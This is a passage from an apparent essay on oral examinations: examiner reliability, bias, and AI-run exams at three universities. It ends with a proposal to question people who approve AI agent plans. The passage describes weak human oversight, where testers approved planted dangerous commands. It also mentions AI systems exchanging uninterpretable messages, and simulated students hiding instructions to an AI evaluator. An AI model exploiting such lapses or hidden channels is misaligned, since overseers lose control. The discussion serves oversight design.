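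The choice of questions probably matters a lot. *Diagnostic Utility*, by Levine, Blair and Clare, reports six studies in which subtle differences in questioning moved people's accuracy in judging honesty reliably above or below chance. Useful questions raised it above 70%, for students as well as experienced judges. A bad question can therefore be worse than none, because it makes honest people look suspicious or liars look honest.

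A reviewer with rehearsed answers has nothing to confess if they sincerely believe they understand the plan. The hospital's examiner can still ask them how they know their answers, as the students were asked. If the question is how they know that the freeze stops every order, the reviewer might honestly reply that they read it in the plan, which would show that they haven't checked it themselves.

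### Helping without giving the answer away

Examiners differ in how much they help. Davis and Karunathilake say that the level of prompting, among other things, varies from candidate to candidate in a traditional viva. Some help is necessary, because a candidate who has misheard a question can't show what they know. But an examiner who rewords a question three times may supply the answer and then give the candidate credit for agreeing with it.

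The framework that Torab-Miandoab and colleagues recommend limits prompts to clarification and requires examiners to document them. That limit is too strict for the hospital. A reviewer there may never have heard of the handhelds, so the examiner has to be able to tell them that the devices store orders when they have no signal.

A better rule would let the examiner supply facts but not conclusions. If the examiner says "Handhelds store orders when they're offline," the reviewer still has to work out where those orders go. Asking "So could an order end up in the wrong database?" gives away almost the whole answer. A recording would let a second examiner check which kind of prompt the reviewer was answering.

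### Severity and training

Some examiners are harsher than others. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that differences in severity made up 84.1% of the variance in scores, but this can't be typical. That share would leave at most 16% for differences in the candidates' abilities, so one examiner's mark would have a reliability of no more than 0.16 for a pass-or-fail decision, whereas Swanson's figures imply about 0.36 for one examiner and one case.

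An examiner's general severity is easier to correct than their impression of one person. An examining board with hundreds of candidates can compare examiners' average marks and adjust those given by harsh examiners, provided that each examiner sees a similar mix of candidates. A hospital examiner might question only five reviewers a year, too few for this comparison. But the hospital could ask all its examiners to mark the same few recorded sessions and see whose marks differ from the rest.

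Torab-Miandoab and colleagues also report that agreement between examiners rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after standardisation or training. They cite no study for these figures, so it is unclear which of the two caused the rise. *The Effect of Standardization on the Reliability* (Crisostomo, 2011) reports a similar improvement after the Philippine Board of Surgery standardised the content and scoring of its oral examination. In records from 2003 to 2010, agreement rose significantly in every content area, both among candidates who passed and among those who failed. However, the study compares different years, so other changes may have contributed.

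Other evidence on training is encouraging but indirect. *Impact of a Structured Faculty Development Program on Reducing Examiner Variability* found that agreement in marking short essay questions rose from 0.79 to 0.91 among trained examiners and fell among untrained ones. But those examiners were all marking the same answers. In a viva, the answers depend partly on what the examiner asks, and training examiners to mark consistently doesn't teach them to ask similar questions.

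Examiners can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a study in rural Tanzania that could check for this, because each role-played performance was meant to be poor, acceptable or excellent. Six people trained for three days and then scored 42 performances. They agreed moderately well about the poor and acceptable ones, but often scored the excellent ones as average.

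Examiners may agree poorly when they can't influence each other. *Poor inter-rater reliability on mock anesthesia oral examinations* concluded this after graders who scored practice examinations in isolation agreed poorly. Two examiners in the same room can see each other nod or frown, and may settle on a similar mark without discussing it. If the hospital uses two examiners, each should write down a verdict before they talk.

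### First impressions

A halo effect occurs when one impression of a person influences the judgement of everything else about them. Thiessen and colleagues list it among the errors that affect oral examiners, along with the primacy effect, in which the first impression outweighs later ones, and the recency effect, in which the latest impression lasts longest.

Halo effects are hard to measure from marks alone, because a candidate who gives a good first answer will often give a good second one by knowing the subject. Swanson's comparison helps a little, since changing examiners between cases stops one examiner's first impression from affecting every mark. Reducing halo effects therefore probably contributed to the improvement from 0.45 to 0.69, but averaging the marks of harsh and lenient examiners also contributed.

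Follow-up questions make the problem worse because the examiner's early impression affects what they ask next. Suppose a reviewer opens with a clear account of the freeze, then says something vague about handhelds. An impressed examiner may assume the reviewer knows the rest and move on. If the reviewer had opened badly, the same vague answer might have led to three more questions. A second examiner who marks the recording can't fully correct for this, because it won't include answers to questions the first examiner didn't ask.

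The hospital could give each examiner a different part of the plan and ask them to mark each topic before starting the next. It could also set a minimum number of follow-up questions per topic, so that someone who starts well still has to answer the rest.

### Accent, ethnicity and gender

A candidate's manner can affect marks too. Davis and Karunathilake cite studies in which viva marks correlated with personality scores, and others in which dress and verbal style influenced the marks. They also quote a remark from 1972 that examiners were merely judging whether a student was "fit to join the club".

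The membership examination of the Royal College of General Practitioners has attracted the most research on ethnic bias. *Does the MRCGP examination discriminate against Asian doctors?* (Wakeford, Farooqi and colleagues, 1992) analysed the results of 3,686 first-time candidates and counted 244 of them as Asian. On the multiple-choice paper, these 244 averaged 42.3 and everyone else 48.6, and the gaps on the other written papers were similar. Most of the difference came from doctors born and trained outside the United Kingdom. Asian doctors born and trained in the country did about as well as everyone else.

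Wakeford and colleagues concluded that the examination didn't systematically discriminate. The multiple-choice gap partly supports this conclusion, since nobody hears a candidate's accent on a multiple-choice paper. But a gap in the written papers doesn't rule out a further gap in the oral. Roberts, Sarangi and colleagues (2000), in *Oral examinations*, report that even among candidates who reached the oral, those from ethnic minorities who had trained overseas did less well.

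Roberts and colleagues suspected that the conversation was part of the reason. As *Performance in the MRCP(UK) Examination 2003–4* summarises their argument, examiners switch between styles of speaking, and candidates used to a different style may misunderstand what the examiners want. For example, "What worries you about the freeze?" sounds personal, but the examiner probably wants a list of risks.

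The same paper describes an examination for hospital physicians in which the combination of examiners' and candidates' ethnicity made a difference at stations that tested talking, but not at those that tested clinical skills. The difference appeared only when two non-white examiners met a non-white candidate. The paper argues that simple prejudice would have appeared at both kinds of station, and suggests that a shared style of speech may have helped these candidates. That is plausible, but prejudice against the way someone speaks would also appear mainly at stations that tested talking.

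Later disputes about general practitioners concerned a different test, the clinical skills assessment, in which candidates hold simulated consultations. *Study raises concerns over racial discrimination in MRCGP exam* (Kmietowicz, 2013) reports that 17% of British ethnic minority doctors failed it at the first attempt, compared with 4.5% of white British candidates. The study behind these figures, *Academic performance of ethnic minority candidates and discrimination in the MRCGP examinations* (Esmail and Roberts, 2013), says racial bias might be one cause. *Performance of ethnic minority versus White doctors in the MRCGP assessment 2016–2021* objects that this claim had no supporting evidence, and notes that a judicial review in 2014 and a later review of the research found no evidence of racial discrimination. Failure rates alone can't show what caused the gap.

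MDDUS's *Communication problems key for overseas doctors failing MRCGP* describes research in which some overseas candidates sounded formulaic to examiners. Speakers of Indian English, among others, found this hard to avoid because their intonation differed from that of local speakers. Yet successful candidates used formulaic phrases more often, fitting them to the patient and the moment. An examiner trying to detect rehearsed answers may therefore mistake an accent for recitation and overlook recitation by a fluent local speaker.

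Evidence on gender is thinner. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues say that bias occasionally lowered women's marks, and that structured formats reduced the problem. They also report that racial disparities in grading shrank after standardisation. Examiners using a structured format still hear a candidate's accent, but they have something else to mark. The hospital's examiner could write down beforehand what a correct answer must contain, such as that the stray order goes to the old database, and accept it in any wording.

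### Thesis defences

A thesis defence leaves even more to the examiners, because they choose the questions themselves and have no model answers. In Britain, two examiners usually question the candidate in private, often for a couple of hours. They don't score individual answers, and their verdict covers both the thesis and the conversation.

Defences in continental Europe are often public. In the Netherlands, a committee approves the thesis first and then questions the candidate for up to an hour in front of colleagues and family. In Sweden, an outside opponent leads the discussion and a separate committee decides the result. Norwegian candidates also give a trial lecture, usually on a topic they receive about two weeks in advance, to test whether their knowledge extends beyond their thesis.

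Outright failure is rare in both systems, but that doesn't show the questions are easy. Supervisors usually hold back weak theses, and British examiners can ask for corrections or a resubmission instead of failing the candidate. Once a Dutch committee has approved the thesis, though, the public questioning can hardly change the outcome. An audience also makes it awkward to press a candidate to the limit of their understanding.

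A British viva has more room to change the examiners' minds. Under rules like Nottingham's, each examiner reports on the thesis before meeting the candidate. A university could compare these reports with the final results to see how often the viva changed the examiners' judgement. Agreement between the two would be hard to interpret, because the candidate may have confirmed a sound judgement, or the examiners may have listened mainly for what fitted their reports.

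Candidates typically prepare by rereading the thesis, drafting answers to likely questions and holding a mock viva with their supervisor. Some of those answers will probably be useful, since Trafford found the same generic questions in different disciplines. But examiners who have read the whole thesis can also ask about its details, such as an odd result in the fourth chapter. The hospital's examiner likewise needs to study the plan before the session instead of reading it along with the reviewer.

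### When the examiner knows less than the candidate

A doctoral candidate often knows more about the thesis topic than either examiner. The examiners can still check whether the answers fit together, ask what evidence supports a claim, and ask what result would have changed the candidate's mind. The War College account suggests asking candidates to explain the problem to someone outside their field, and an examiner with little specialist knowledge can make that request sincerely.

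Ignorance can even lead to good questions. An examiner who knows nothing about the hospital's equipment might ask how orders get into the database. If the reviewer says that staff enter them on computers and handhelds, that answer can lead the examiner to the right question, which is what happens when one of those devices is switched off or loses its signal.

The examiner may still be unable to judge the reply. If the reviewer says that the handheld will find the new database by itself, the examiner cannot tell whether this is true and may believe it because the reviewer sounds confident.

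Two examiners with different knowledge would help, such as a ward nurse and a database engineer. Between them, they would know what a handheld does when it loses its signal and where its orders go. The hospital can also have the examiner write down every factual claim they can't assess, and have someone who knows the equipment check those claims before anyone gives a verdict.

None of this helps if the reviewer doesn't mention the handhelds and neither examiner has heard of them. The examiners should therefore spend time on a ward before the session, watching how staff place orders.

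## What questioning costs, and examinations run by AI

An examiner who studies the plan, visits the ward and then questions one reviewer at a time can't examine many people in a week. In a large university course, even short oral examinations take many hours. Sarne and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ellis and colleagues of an introductory computing course with 628 students, in which 21 members of staff gave every student two five-minute oral examinations. This took about 180 staff hours. The conversations themselves add up to only 105 hours, so each five-minute examination took nearly nine minutes of staff time. Students' marks on the two examinations correlated at 0.34, so even 180 hours of work gave only a rough measure of each student.

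Longer examinations take more of examiners' time. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a report in which examining 40 students took 20 hours of the final week. The American Board of Surgery's examination has three half-hour sessions with two examiners each, so each candidate takes three hours of surgeons' time, not counting writing the cases. At that rate, 628 students would take almost 1,900 hours of examiners' time.

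Rooms can be as hard to find as examiners. HERDSA's *Interactive orals at scale* describes ten-minute conversations with 230 students about lesson plans they had written. The conversations add up to about 38 hours, roughly one working week, but the teachers had to book quiet rooms for three weeks.

Examining people in groups saves time. Barba and Stegner (2026), in *The Conversational Exam*, examined 58 engineering students in two days by having small groups write code live and explain their reasoning. The students share the examiner's attention, though, so each presumably faces fewer follow-up questions. Having an AI system ask the questions saves more time, and three universities have recently tried it.

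### A voice examiner in New York

Students on a course about AI products at New York University handed in thoughtful project reports, but when their teachers questioned them in class, many couldn't explain a single decision from their own work. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe the spoken examination they built in response. It served as the final examination for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026, and works like this:

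1. The system greets the student and checks who they are.
2. An AI agent with a short description of the student's project asks about its aims, data, testing and likely failures.
3. Another agent discusses one of eight business cases from the course, making up its questions as the conversation goes along.
4. Three language models from different companies (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) read the transcript separately. Each gives 0 to 4 marks for five aspects of the student's performance and quotes the student's words as evidence.
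5. Each model reads the other two's marks and reasons, without knowing which models wrote them, and then changes its own marks or defends them.
6. Claude combines the results into a mark out of 20 and writes feedback for the student.

Reading each other's reasons made the models agree much more. In the autumn, all three gave the same mark 29% of the time before this step and 74% after it. In the spring, the figure rose from 49% to 86%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is usually expected to reach 0.80, rose from 0.52 to 0.86 in the autumn and from 0.65 to 0.90 in the spring.

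Human examiners who can see each other's reactions may also settle on similar marks, so agreement isn't necessarily a good sign. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models changed their marks because of evidence, not conformity. Gemini initially gave the highest marks, averaging 16.3 against Claude's 13.0, and changed its marks the most. In one examination, a model lowered a mark because another had pointed out that the student never considered the project's wider effects. It kept a different mark unchanged, quoting the student's plan to refer problems to company lawyers. Such examples are encouraging, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they can't rule out conformity. The earlier figures, 0.52 and 0.65, are a fairer comparison with human examiners who mark separately.

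The three models also marked the same conversation. Their agreement therefore doesn't show how the student would have done with other questions.

A person checks the result if Claude and GPT-5 end up more than one mark apart, or if Gemini is more than two marks from their midpoint. This rule picked out one of the 37 students in the spring. It can't catch a mistake that all three models make.

#### What the examination cost

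A voice subscription of $99 a month covered all the speaking time. The only other charge was for grading, which cost $0.29 per examination in the autumn and an estimated $0.96 in the spring. The increase was mostly due to using a more expensive model to decide the final mark. A university that used up its subscription would pay $0.08 for each extra minute of speech, so a 30-minute examination would cost about $3.40, including grading. At that rate, the spring examinations would have cost about $4.10 per student, including abandoned sessions and connection tests.

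Paying two people $25 an hour to examine and mark for the same 30 minutes would cost $25. The AI examination is much cheaper even with the voice charges, which prices below a dollar leave out. None of the figures includes the four to eight hours it took to write a new examination, or the time people spent supervising it and checking disputed marks.

#### What went wrong

In the autumn, 31% of the examiner's question turns contained two or more separate questions. In one turn it asked who the product's user was, what that person would do differently, how the student would measure success and what might get worse as a result. Instructions to ask one question at a time didn't stop this. For the spring, Ipeirotis and Rizakos added software that detected such turns and made the model try again, and the share fell to 11%.

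The grading models had instructions to mark only the parts of a bundled question that a student answered. This was fair to anyone who lost track, but it also lets a student with rehearsed answers pick the part they know.

This examiner also chose the same case in six of its first seven sessions, despite an instruction to choose at random. If the choice among the eight cases had been random, that would happen about once in 5,000 tries. When Ipeirotis and Rizakos removed the case, which was about the property company Zillow's house-buying business, the examiner chose one on predictive policing in 14 of the next 22 sessions. In the spring, ordinary software made the random choice instead. All eight cases then came up, none in more than 22% of the sessions.

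The examiner also interrupted students who were thinking, asking after five seconds of silence whether they were still there. Raising the limit to 15 seconds didn't solve the problem, so Ipeirotis and Rizakos plan to use 30. When students asked it to repeat a question, it tended to reword the question and change its meaning. In the autumn, its voice was cloned from a professor's conference speech, and students found it aggressive.

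#### What students thought

Ipeirotis and Rizakos surveyed the students before releasing their grades. Thirty replied in the autumn and 32 in the spring.

| Share of students who | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that it tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Found the questions clear | 33% | 78% |
| Thought the examiner was fair | 33% | 56% |
| Found it more stressful than a written examination | 83% | 63% |
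| Thought it measured understanding worse than a written examination | 50% | 41% |
| Thought it measured understanding better than a written examination | 20% | 22% |
| Would prefer a written examination | 57% | 53% |
| Would prefer an AI oral examination | 13% | 25% |
| Would prefer a human oral examination | 27% | 19% |

Most students agreed that the examination tested their understanding. But when they compared it with a written paper, about twice as many thought it tested understanding worse as thought it did so better.

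The repairs made between the two terms probably explain some of the improvement in clarity and stress, though the students were also different. Complaints that adaptive questions are unfair, because some students get harder ones, became more common in the spring. An international student said the hard part was putting thoughts into English under pressure rather than knowing the material. But some students with anxiety found the AI examiner less stressful than their usual examinations.

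### An examiner that reads the student's code

The New York examiner had only a description of each project. At Bar-Ilan University, the examiner that Sarne and colleagues built reads the student's actual work. In spring 2026 it examined 247 students on an operating systems course, over three programming exercises and 546 sittings. Students could use AI to write their programs, but they had to explain the result in a typed conversation of 16 minutes:

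1. Before the examination, the system drafts topics from the assignment, and staff remove those that are unfair or too easy to answer from the instructions.
2. Ordinary software selects a few topics for each student, so the choice doesn't depend on a language model's idea of randomness.
3. The AI examiner reads the student's program and turns one topic into a question about particular lines, which the screen highlights.
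4. It scores the answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more normally leads to a harder question, and 2.5 or less to an easier one.
5. After three questions, one AI agent marks the conversation without direct access to the program. Another marks the program without seeing the conversation. The conversation counts for three quarters of the final mark.

One student's program had a function that received a signal and did nothing with it. The examiner asked why the program didn't print its message there. The student gave practical reasons but missed the main one, that printing at that moment isn't safe, and scored 3. The examiner next asked what another function reset and why, and the student scored 4. The examiner then asked a harder question, about how the program kept its messages in the right order whichever signals were waiting. The student scored 5 on that question and 91 out of 100 for the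 conversation.

The examiner can also ask what the program would do with a different input or after a change to the code. Ylikoski's account of understanding calls for such questions about altered circumstances, and an explanation of what the program does now may not answer them.

#### What the marks were related to

Sarne and colleagues set their main criteria before extracting any examination data for analysis. On the third exercise, students' oral marks had practically no correlation with the quality of their code (−0.073). Students' average grades across their degrees correlated with their oral marks (0.419) but hardly at all with the quality of their code (0.045).

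That result supports the examination, because students who could explain their programs tended to do well elsewhere, while students with good programs didn't. The course's automated tests were even less informative. On the second exercise, 99.4% of the examined students scored 90 or more on the tests, yet their oral marks ranged from 15 to 93.

Degree grades don't measure how well someone understands a particular program. Students with high grades may also write more fluently, prepare more thoroughly or be better at taking tests, and nobody measured fluency or test-taking skill. Longer answers earned higher marks, but allowing for length lowered the correlation between marks and degree grades only from 0.415 to 0.349, so length explains part of the relationship but not most of it.

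The system marked very consistently. When Sarne and colleagues had it mark 50 of the conversations five more times, the reliability of a single marking was 0.978. But students' marks in two examinations correlated at only 0.313, close to the 0.34 that Ellis and colleagues found with human examiners. The two examinations covered different exercises, so some students will really have understood one program better than the other. If all the disagreement were error, it would take about nine examinations to reach a reliability of 0.80, according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

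Leaks don't seem to have helped much. Topics recurred within each exercise, but students who were examined later did no better overall than those examined earlier.

#### The same mistake 148 times

Human examiners make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when several people examine. An AI examiner can repeat one mistake for a whole class. In one course, staff had given students a faulty file for the third exercise, and the AI agent that marked the programs took points off for the fault in 148 of 216 cases. After thirteen students appealed, the course corrected everyone's marks.

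A repeated mistake is easier to find and correct than 148 separate ones, but somebody has to notice it. Ten other appeals concerned the first two exercises. Across the course, five appeals challenged the oral mark, and the teaching assistants upheld all five. They may well have missed other errors, since students whose marks were too high had no reason to appeal.

#### Where the staff time went

The language models cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average, and cloud computing added about $0.36. A human examiner would have needed 146 hours for the same conversations, not counting time spent reading code or writing feedback.

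The AI examination also took staff time. A teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running it, checking topics took two to three hours per exercise, and the instructor spent about six hours watching samples of the camera recordings, for a total of roughly 55 hours. Building the system took about 80 more, so in its first term the AI examination took nearly as much staff time as the human conversations would have. The system saves time when a course reuses it or has more students, because most of this work doesn't grow with the number of sittings.

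Students who took the examination in the first exercise rated it lower afterwards than they had expected to. By the third exercise, almost everyone was taking it for the second time, and ratings rose afterwards. But only about half of the students answered both surveys, and they had higher marks than the rest.

### A hidden evaluator in Illinois

An examiner who knows the right answer may give it away while trying to help. Challen and Zilles, at the University of Illinois, tried to prevent this by dividing the job between two AI agents, an interviewer and an evaluator. Only the interviewer talks to the student, and it does not have the marking guide or the model answers, which are given to the evaluator.

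After each typed message from the student, the evaluator compares the conversation with the marking guide and sends the interviewer a short instruction, such as "ask for more detail" or "move on". The interviewer then writes the question. If the hospital used this arrangement, only the evaluator would have the information that late orders go to the old database, so the interviewer would have no answer to give a reviewer who begged for it.

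The marks depend on how much help the student needed. One question is how the Turing test works. A student who describes the questioner, the person and the machine after a general prompt gets full credit for that point. A student who mentions them only when the interviewer asks who takes part gets partial credit, and one who just repeats what the interviewer said gets none.

#### Simulated students and an invented subject

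Challen and Zilles tested the system on language models playing students who knew all, part or none of the material. Other simulated students tried to cheat, for example by demanding the answers, confidently making things up or hiding instructions to the evaluator in their replies.

A language model playing a student who doesn't understand the Turing test may still give a correct answer, because its training covered the test. Challen and Zilles therefore invented a subject, the "Korvath Procedure" for judging simulated ecosystems, and gave each simulated student only the facts its character should know. After revisions, all 11 received the intended grades, and the conversations passed all 619 automatic checks.

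None of these simulated students had rehearsed answers without understanding them, and such a student would be difficult to simulate. Using an invented subject controls which facts a language model has, but the model can still reason from those facts. To simulate this student, it would have to imitate being unable to draw a conclusion, and the imitation might not resemble how a real person gets stuck.

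#### Generous grades and a leak

The system then held 41 conversations with students on an 11-person AI literacy course. Each conversation typically cost $0.27. The grades didn't count towards the course. Half of the 40 graded conversations received the top grade.

After the course, Challen and Zilles had another model, Claude Fable 5, mark the full transcripts without seeing the original grades. It gave the same grade in only 35% of cases, and awarded two top grades instead of 20. The model that had run the examination was also much stricter when it marked the full transcripts afterwards, so the difference came mainly from grading during the conversation. The live evaluator often gave full credit for points that the interviewer had drawn out with detailed questions.

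Another simulated student showed how this could happen. It knew all the material but supplied only one fact each time it was asked a question. It should have received a middling grade at best, but the live system gave it the top one. In response to its short replies, the evaluator had included terms from the model answer in its instructions to the interviewer, which had passed them on to the student. So separating the two agents makes leaks less likely but doesn't prevent them. Challen and Zilles now plan to use the live grades only to steer the conversation, and to take the final grade from a second reading of the whole transcript.

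### What the three systems haven't shown

All three systems can hold a long examination cheaply and keep a full record of it, but there is much less evidence that they reach the right verdict.

| | New York | Bar-Ilan | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 247 | 11 |
| Answers | Spoken | Typed | Typed |
| Model and voice cost per examination | $0.29 to $0.96, or about $3.40 with voice charges | At most $1.37 | About $0.27 |
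| Counted towards the course grade | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human check of the marks | Instructor and assistant marked 36 examinations, not blinded | Assistants read samples and decided appeals | Both authors marked ten transcripts, blind to the AI grade |

None of the three has compared its marks with those of independent experts who didn't know the AI's marks. In New York, the instructor's marks were closest to the most generous model's. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their lower marks. The models may have identified real weaknesses, or the instructor may have found three confidently written arguments hard to resist.

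The Illinois check was blind, but one of the two human markers had developed the system and its marking guide, and the ten transcripts included more than the usual share on which the AI graders disagreed. The human markers gave the same grade on six transcripts and were two grades apart on one. Two AI models marking the same ten agreed on seven. A sample this small shows only that the models disagree about as much as human markers do.

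Blind marking of transcripts would test only the AI's marking. To test its questioning as well, human experts would need to examine some of the same students on the same work, without seeing the AI's results.

None of the three has tested whether it catches rehearsed understanding. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a scripted answer breaks down within one or two follow-ups, and that a student who has rehearsed enough to survive them has learned the material. That last claim is reasonable if the student can also handle new kinds of question. A university could check quite easily whether scripted answers break down so quickly. It could give some volunteers a program they hadn't written and an evening to memorise an explanation of it, give others time to work through the program properly, and see whether the examiner could tell the two groups apart.

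The systems may also treat some groups unfairly. Ipeirotis and Rizakos haven't compared results between groups, and they point out that a spoken examination favours people who can compose an answer quickly. Bar-Ilan's typed examination gave students time to revise their answers and a choice of Hebrew or English, though it presumably favours fast typists.

### AI job interviews

Employers have tested AI questioning on a much larger scale. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report an experiment that randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to interviews with human recruiters or an AI voice agent, though some applicants could choose. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters assessed every interview and decided whom to hire, so the experiment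 isolates the effect of who asks the questions.

Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. In an earlier summary of the results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 18% more of them started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. The AI interviews therefore led the firm to hire more people. The last two figures are shares of all applicants, so they imply that these hires were about as likely to stay as those interviewed by humans. Jabarian and Henkel also found no drop in the productivity of the people hired after AI interviews.

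Jabarian and Henkel's explanation is relevant to the dispute about structure because it shows that an interviewer can cover topics consistently and still ask follow-up questions. In the transcripts, the AI covered topics more consistently than human recruiters did but still responded to what each applicant said, and such interviews tended to bring out more useful information.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters needed about twice as long to review them. Still, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

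*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) comes closer to a blind check. Recruiters drew up shortlists either from CVs alone or with the help of AI interviews. Human interviewers then met the candidates without knowing which method had selected them. The pass rate for candidates from the AI-assisted shortlists was 17.5 percentage points higher in one experiment and 20 points higher in the other. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second could be due to chance. Three quarters of the people invited to an AI interview didn't complete it.

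These results are good evidence that an AI system can ask useful questions, but weaker evidence that it can recognise understanding. People who answer customers' calls need to speak clearly and keep a conversation going, so an interview that rewards fluency may pick the right people for that job. The hospital's examiner has to judge whether the reviewer knows where a stray order goes, however fluently the reviewer speaks.

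### Live AI help and supervised rooms

The New York students took the examination wherever they liked, on their own computers. They had to record themselves, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that this can't fully prevent a student from getting answers from a second AI system through an earpiece. A student who repeated such answers naturally would leave no sign in the transcript or video. Camera-equipped glasses and screens out of view cause the same problem, which also affects remote interviews with human examiners.

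Follow-up questions don't solve Shieber's problem of the hidden helper. Four AI systems passed the US Army War College's oral examination on their own, so a student who repeated such a system's answers might pass too. Giving people longer to think, as the New York system now plans to do, is fairer to slow speakers but also gives a helper more time.

Typed examinations are even easier to cheat in, because a student can copy the question into another AI system and paste back the reply. One of the AI models that marked the Illinois transcripts flagged, without being prompted to, a sharp contrast between a student's casual messages and their polished answers. A sudden change of style is a reason to ask more questions in person, but it isn't proof of cheating, because people write more carefully when they answer an examiner than when they chat.

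None of these examinations measured live help, so it is hard to judge from them how common it has become. Sarne and colleagues cite British surveys in which 88% of undergraduates in 2025 and 94% in 2026 said they used generative AI to help with assessed work. Much of that use is probably permitted, and most presumably happens before students hand in the work. The surveys show that nearly every student knows how to get help from AI, but not how many do it during an examination.

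The designers of these systems have mostly responded by bringing students back into supervised rooms. In *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, Church, Drake and Harris (2025) describe a prototype they built to question students about their essays. They conclude that universities would have to run it on secure computers with invigilators present, because students could otherwise paste in answers from another AI system. The Illinois system began as unsupervised practice, but in May 2026 Challen and Zilles also tried it as a supervised examination on locked-down university computers. They recommend leaving the practice sessions open and giving credit only for the supervised ones.

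Bar-Ilan used a room without an invigilator. Students left their belongings in a corner and sat at a computer that blocked other programs, while two cameras recorded them. The instructor found no violations but watched only about five minutes of each hour of recording, so a quick look at a hidden phone would probably have gone unnoticed. Sarne and colleagues argue that widespread cheating would most likely have raised weaker students' marks and so weakened the correlation between exam marks and degree grades. The correlation they found therefore makes widespread cheating less likely, though a few students could have cheated without changing it much.

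A controlled room takes away what the New York students liked best, choosing when and where to sit the examination. But it needn't cost as much as questioning by people. Bar-Ilan held all 546 sittings on a single computer, and students booked their own times.

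## Questioning the people who approve AI plans

Under the proposal for AI agents, an AI system may carry out a plan only if a human reviewer understands it and shows this by answering live questions before approving it. Requiring understanding rules out any plan that no available reviewer can follow, however good the plan is. The questions are needed because a reviewer's signature, or their own word that they understand, is poor evidence that they do.

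### Who has argued for such limits

The idea that people should approve AI plans has better-known advocates than the idea of questioning those people about what they approve. The researcher Eric Drexler argues that people should use AI for large tasks through "open agencies" instead of single powerful agents. A single agent might make its plans internally, where nobody can read them. In an open agency, some AI systems propose competing plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps with fixed budgets and schedules. According to *Role Architectures*, people choose between the plans, and AI systems help by evaluating and explaining the options.

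Drexler asks for less than full understanding. The proposing systems must write out their plans so that other systems can act on them, and Drexler expects people to be able to read them too, "with caveats". A badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But Drexler accepts that AI systems may exchange messages nobody can interpret while they work on a proposal, since ordinary language isn't adequate for design work even among people. The hospital's reviewer might then follow all three stages of the plan without being able to learn why the AI systems preferred it to another.

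Competing plans would be useful to an examiner, who could ask the reviewer what could go wrong under the rejected plan but not under the chosen one. This is a good follow-up question because the reviewer has to know the purpose of the differences between the plans to answer it.

The researcher known as Davidad borrowed Drexler's term for a more demanding design, the Open Agency Architecture. In this design, as *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* explains, the AI system delivers a strategy with a proof that it meets requirements set beforehand, and people can scrutinise the strategy before using it. The strategy is a neural network, which nobody can read like a list of steps, so a reviewer would mainly have to understand the requirements. If one requirement is that no drug order goes missing during the switch, an examiner could ask whether an order counts as missing while it sits on a nurse's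 handheld. The proof can't settle that if whoever wrote the requirement never thought of handhelds.

Neither design includes an examiner who questions the reviewer. Lumbroso comes closer by complaining that nobody checks human overseers for comprehension, but does not show that live questioning would work as such a check. The second part of the proposal therefore rests mostly on evidence from other fields.

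### How many approvals people give

Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, can ask its user for permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers make dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day and approve 97% of the prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless.

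In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. Both are reasons to expect people to do better at their real jobs, but perhaps not much better.

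When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. That suggests they read plans more carefully than single commands, which is encouraging because the proposal is about plans. But users may understand a plan and reject it because they wanted something else, or approve a plan they don't understand because it looks sensible.

Anthropic doesn't say how many plans a person approves in a day. Suppose it is 40, and each needs 15 minutes of questioning:

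$$40 \times 15 \text{ minutes} = 600 \text{ minutes} = 10 \text{ hours}$$

A human examiner would spend the same ten hours. Using an AI examiner would save the human examiner's time but not the reviewer's, and would probably cost a few dollars a session at most.

The reviewer also has to study the plans. At 30 minutes each, 40 plans take 20 hours, so nobody could understand them all in a day, even without questioning. Study and questioning together take 45 minutes a plan, so a reviewer can finish ten plans in an eight-hour day. Questioning people about single commands isn't feasible, since 200 of them would take 50 hours.

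AI systems could instead ask for fewer, larger approvals, at the risky or irreversible points that the Singapore Consensus recommends. Larger plans take longer to study, so review time would fall by less than the number of approvals. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction by making an automated check of each command the default for many users. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, which presumably include deleting a hospital's old database.

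### Why a pass on one plan doesn't cover the next

Because of content specificity, passing on one plan is only weak evidence that a reviewer will pass on the next. This makes it hard for the hospital to justify questioning each reviewer once and trusting them from then on, even though that would save a great deal of time. In the medical evidence, the reliability of a single case is roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which is also roughly the correlation between marks on one case and marks on another. If marks follow a bell curve and half of all reviewers pass on any given plan, someone who passes on one plan has a 60% to 63% chance of passing on the next, compared with 50% for someone nobody has questioned.

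Plans of the same kind may be more alike than medical cases. A reviewer who has handled five database moves will probably know to ask about devices that store data. The hospital could let one pass cover similar plans for a while and question the reviewer again when the kind of plan changes. This would be risky for irreversible steps, because the fault in the hospital's plan came from a detail about its own equipment.

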